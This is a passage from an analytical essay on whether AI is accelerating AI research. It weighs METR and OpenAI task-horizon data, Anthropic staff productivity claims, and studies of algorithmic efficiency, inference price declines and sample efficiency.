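Both yardsticks rely mainly on tasks that a computer can grade. METR has tried to broaden its tests, and in November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

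*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported how often agents complete the research tasks its staff give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March rate for tasks half as long. But success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

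These figures imply a time horizon of roughly two or three hours, far below the 16 hours at which METR's tasks stop being reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He adds that at an 80% success rate, the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on those charts predicted.

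He is right that a long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't carry over directly to research, and METR gives the same warning. But the hours aren't fully comparable, because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code well. Two hours of an insider's work could take a newcomer a whole day, so this explains part of the difference. It doesn't explain the slow growth between June and October, which is stronger evidence against a general acceleration. But four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks may have shifted.

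### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those with access to the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure staff gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

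METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people put little effort into answering. In May 2026, METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of its question. People also tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work, as wunan points out in a discussion of another set of self-reports.

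Even an accurate answer wouldn't directly measure the company's progress. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and didn't help with the rest, they would finish everything about twice as fast.

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their AI agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of their computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as well as the full team without agents, the agents multiply the team's work by about 1.7. The answers are still opinions, but this is a better question because people have to weigh AI against something whose value they know. The 1.7 figure is much closer to METR's estimate than to 12.

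Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's main software, according to Benzinga (2026). It is hard to tell from that share how much faster AI makes the work. If AI adds nine lines for every line that people write, its share is 90% whether those nine lines run an important experiment or draw an unnecessary chart.

The total amount of code may be more informative. Thomas Kwa of METR has analysed what a rise in that total implies about the pace of research. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and of other work, such as choosing experiments. Even if coding became instant, the other work would take as long as before, so researchers could only finish projects twice as fast and would produce at most twice as much code.

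If the amount of code rose eightfold instead, this strict version of the bottleneck couldn't be right. Either extra code can partly replace other work, or researchers are writing much more code per project for little benefit. If coding and other work mattered equally and could partly replace each other, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work might multiply research output by about 2.8, the square root of eight. If the extra code had little value, the gain could be close to nothing. One reply to Kwa describes testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

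Revenue growth also seems to be speeding up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company grows faster.

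### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the gain at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The uncertainty in all these estimates is far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2.

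METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

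On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited the overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

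## How much of the recent gain comes from better learning?

A model can score higher without being a better learner. Its developer may have used more training compute, collected more or better data, or let the model work longer on each question. A test score doesn't show whether the developer did one of these things or improved the learning method. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI help with research, but that help could have gone into any of these four changes.

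### Splitting one gain

Suppose a company's old model gets 40% on a test and its new one gets 70%. The new model had more training compute, better data, more time to think and an improved learning method. To find out how much each change contributed, the company's researchers start from the old model and make the changes one at a time. The table shows made-up results, in percentage points, for two different orders of making the changes.

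| Change | Gain if the method changes last | Gain if the method changes first |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | 8 | 7 |
| Better data | 10 | 8 |
| More computation at the time of use | 8 | 6 |
| Better learning method | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

The learning method gets 13% of the credit when the changes are added in one order and 30% in another. Both figures are valid, because the changes partly correct the same mistakes and whichever is added first gets the credit for fixing those. The researchers could average over all 24 possible orders, which would take eight training runs, each tested with short and long thinking.

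Outsiders can't do this with the leading models. They can estimate what extra training compute contributed, and they usually call the remainder software progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this with an index that combines many tests. It first measures how much a model's capability rises with training compute within one family of models (k), and then how much capability rises each year at the same training compute (Δb). The yearly gain in efficiency is

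e^(Δb / k).

For Meta's first Llama models, k is 0.18 and Δb is 0.30, so a year of software progress was worth about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. According to Tadepalli, growth in training compute added another 0.27 units a year on the same index. Software accounts for slightly more than half of the total, but that share includes better data and longer thinking as well as better learning methods, so I would treat it as a rough upper limit on what learning methods contributed.

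Longer thinking seems to contribute a lot to the recent gain. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Part of the difference comes from training models to reason, and part from the extra computation they use on each question.

Longer thinking also costs more, but higher spending can't explain the whole gain. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how quickly the length of tasks that models can complete grew when it counted only runs under a cost limit. The length doubled about every three months, whether the limit was loose or strict. One weakness is that models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make the strict limits look easier to meet than they are.

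### From 22,000-fold to 2.6-fold

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually start from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the whole period, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold.

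Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements behind that number. They trained small models with and without well-known innovations, such as better ways of encoding each token's position in the text. Most of these innovations reduced the compute needed for training by less than half. Multiplying the separate efficiency gains, including the Transformer's, gave a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design.

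The missing gains seem to come from innovations that help more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's training compute to reach a fairly high loss, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. If this trend continued up to the largest models of 2023, the Transformer's advantage would be 352-fold. Training smaller models on more text, as the Chinchilla study recommended, adds a factor of 3.7. Everything else the researchers could account for comes to a factor of about 2.6 over eleven years.

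This makes it hard to give a single rate of progress. Suppose the advantage of a new design triples whenever training compute grows a hundredfold. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. Researchers who compare each year's models with the old design will then see efficiency triple in that time, even if nobody has invented anything, while those who compare them with the first models of the new design will see no progress.

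The next table compares the main estimates. The last column shows the value of Tadepalli's efficiency returns that each estimate would imply on its own. An intelligence explosion requires returns above one.

| What the estimate measures | Period | Yearly gain | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for fixed performance, language models | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| The same, image recognition | From 2012 | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
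| Only gains that don't depend on scale, language models | 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |
| Price of running open models at a fixed score, adjusted for hardware | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |

Tadepalli gives the last estimate half the weight and each of the others a sixth, which produces his central value of 1.07. Without the estimate that excludes gains from scale, the same method would give about 1.26. This difference helps explain why he found efficiency growth to be the largest uncertainty about an explosion.

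I think the 1.1-fold figure is too low a forecast for a company with a fixed stock of chips. If the company already trains very large models and discovers something as good as the Transformer, it gets the whole benefit at its present scale without waiting for more chips. But small experiments might make the discovery look much less valuable than it is, and a company that never expands can't get the extra gains that growth used to bring. The 352-fold advantage is also a very long extrapolation, because Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, about 1/14,000 as many as Llama 3.

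The estimates also treat data differently. Gundlach and colleagues left better data out of their total because estimates of its effect, up to threefold, were too uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets yearly gains of four- to eightfold partly because it includes gains from data. In the older estimate, it is also hard to separate the effects of compute and newer methods, because models trained with more compute tend to use newer methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

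### Thirteen times cheaper every year

The cost of using AI has fallen much faster than any of these estimates. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five tests of maths, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. (Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that the cost includes all the tokens a model uses, and that 75% here means 75% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.)

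A price can fall without any change in the model. OpenAI lowered Luna's price three weeks after launch because it had made the systems that run the model more efficient, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists better hardware and lower profit margins as other possible causes. Shrinking margins may explain why prices fall fastest at first, by 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new and by 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

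The 3.2-fold estimate in the table avoids some of these problems. It excludes hardware improvements of about 1.3-fold a year and uses only open models, which any company can run, so there is less room for high margins. But it still includes savings that have little to do with better learning.

Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model can become cheaper to use while learning less efficiently. A model a third the size of the original Chinchilla model costs about a third as much to run per token, but it would need almost seven times as much data and 2.3 times as much training compute to reach the same loss. Developers often accept this trade-off because they train a model once and run it billions of times. They can also train a small model on a large one's answers, but somebody has to train the large one first.

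A more sample-efficient method could raise prices. The ensembles in the NanoGPT Slowrun, for example, need less training text but cost more to run.

Other ways of measuring prices give much smaller declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of 3,208 models from 86 providers for quality and found that they roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which offset the lower price per token. Much of the disagreement with Epoch AI's figure probably arises because Roodman and Bye assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can reach the score, while Zhu follows the market as a whole.

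The choice of tests also matters. When Zhu excluded tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the yearly price change moved by 0.49 log points, or a factor of about 1.6. Although existing abilities are quickly getting cheaper, new ones still take more and more resources to create. The cost of training a leading model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

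### Does fast copying show that data is the cause?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that most of the recent gain must come from data because rivals catch up so quickly. He cites an Epoch AI finding that open models are only four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can send millions of questions to a public model and train on the answers, but it can't see the leader's training tricks, settings or small changes to the architecture. If most of the progress came from those, Patel argues, catching up would take longer.

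Interconnects supports part of this. It reports that developers have long used the same basic objectives in the later stages of training, and that scores rose quickly because smaller models learned from bigger, stronger ones. Developers also pay for new training data that looks almost identical to popular tests.

But rivals could catch up just as quickly if the leader had a much better learning method. Suppose a company finds a way to train a model on a tenth of the usual data. Its competitors can copy the model's answers without learning how the company trained it. The short delay is therefore much better evidence of how the followers improve than of how the leader does.

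Important methods don't always stay secret, either. The two largest gains in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, the Transformer and the Chinchilla study's advice, came from published papers. Every company could use them, so they produced a great deal of progress without giving any one company a lasting lead.

A difference in computing power alone could also produce a delay of about four months. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A leader whose training compute grows fourfold a year has 1.6 times as much after four months. A rival with the same data and methods but only 63% of the leader's compute would always be about four months behind, even if it copied nothing.

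Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether developers keep up by copying other models' answers. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI had nearly equal ratings when people voted for the better of two answers. Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points, which means people would prefer its answer about 53% of the time. All four are large companies with their own data and researchers, so copying is a less obvious explanation for their similar ratings than it would be for a small follower's. The gap between open and closed models briefly disappeared in 2024, then returned in 2025. If copying answers were enough for open models to keep up, something must have made copying harder in 2025.

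I still think Patel is probably right that data explains a large part of the gain. Forethought, which is much more optimistic about an intelligence explosion, also finds it plausible that better data accounts for a large fraction of measured efficiency gains. But the four-month delay is weak evidence for this.

Part of the disagreement is about how to classify reinforcement learning. Patel describes it as a way of making data. Forethought counts it as a new technique, and credits such techniques with keeping up the pace of progress in 2025, when good internet text was running short. In the example with four changes, reinforcement learning could go in the row for data, training compute or the learning method.

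### Counting the examples

These studies measure training compute, dollars or test scores. None measures whether a model from 2026 needs fewer examples than one from 2023 to learn the same thing. Patel gives no measurement to support his doubts about recent progress in sample efficiency either. AI companies may have measured sample efficiency privately. Among public efforts, the Slowrun comes closest to measuring it, because every entrant gets the same text, but it began only in 2026 and uses very little text.

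A direct test would measure how much text the training methods of 2023 and of 2026 each need to reach the same level of skill. Researchers would train models from scratch with each year's methods, on larger and larger samples from the same collection of text. Both years' methods would need equally careful tuning, or the older ones might do worse only because of poor settings. The models would also need the same amount of time to think when their skill is measured. Researchers should either equalize training compute or report it with the result, since developers can often save data by using more compute. They should also repeat the comparison at several levels of skill, because a method that saves little data in a small run may save far more in a large one.

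Another test would use models that companies have already released. Researchers could invent a programming language after all the models had finished training, then count how many examples each model needs to solve 80% of a set of problems in it. Suppose a 2023 model needs 800 examples and a 2026 model needs 200. The newer model is four times as sample-efficient at this task, but it may learn faster just because it was trained on more text about programming. Players in the video-game experiment likewise learned faster because they already knew what ladders and keys were for.

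Separating the two explanations would require training a third model with the 2023 method on the 2026 data, at the same size and with the same training compute as the newest model. If this third model needed 250 examples, data and scale would explain a factor of 3.2, and the better method a factor of only 1.25. Outside researchers could test the first two models wherever companies let customers train them further, but only the developer has both the old method and the new data needed to build the third.
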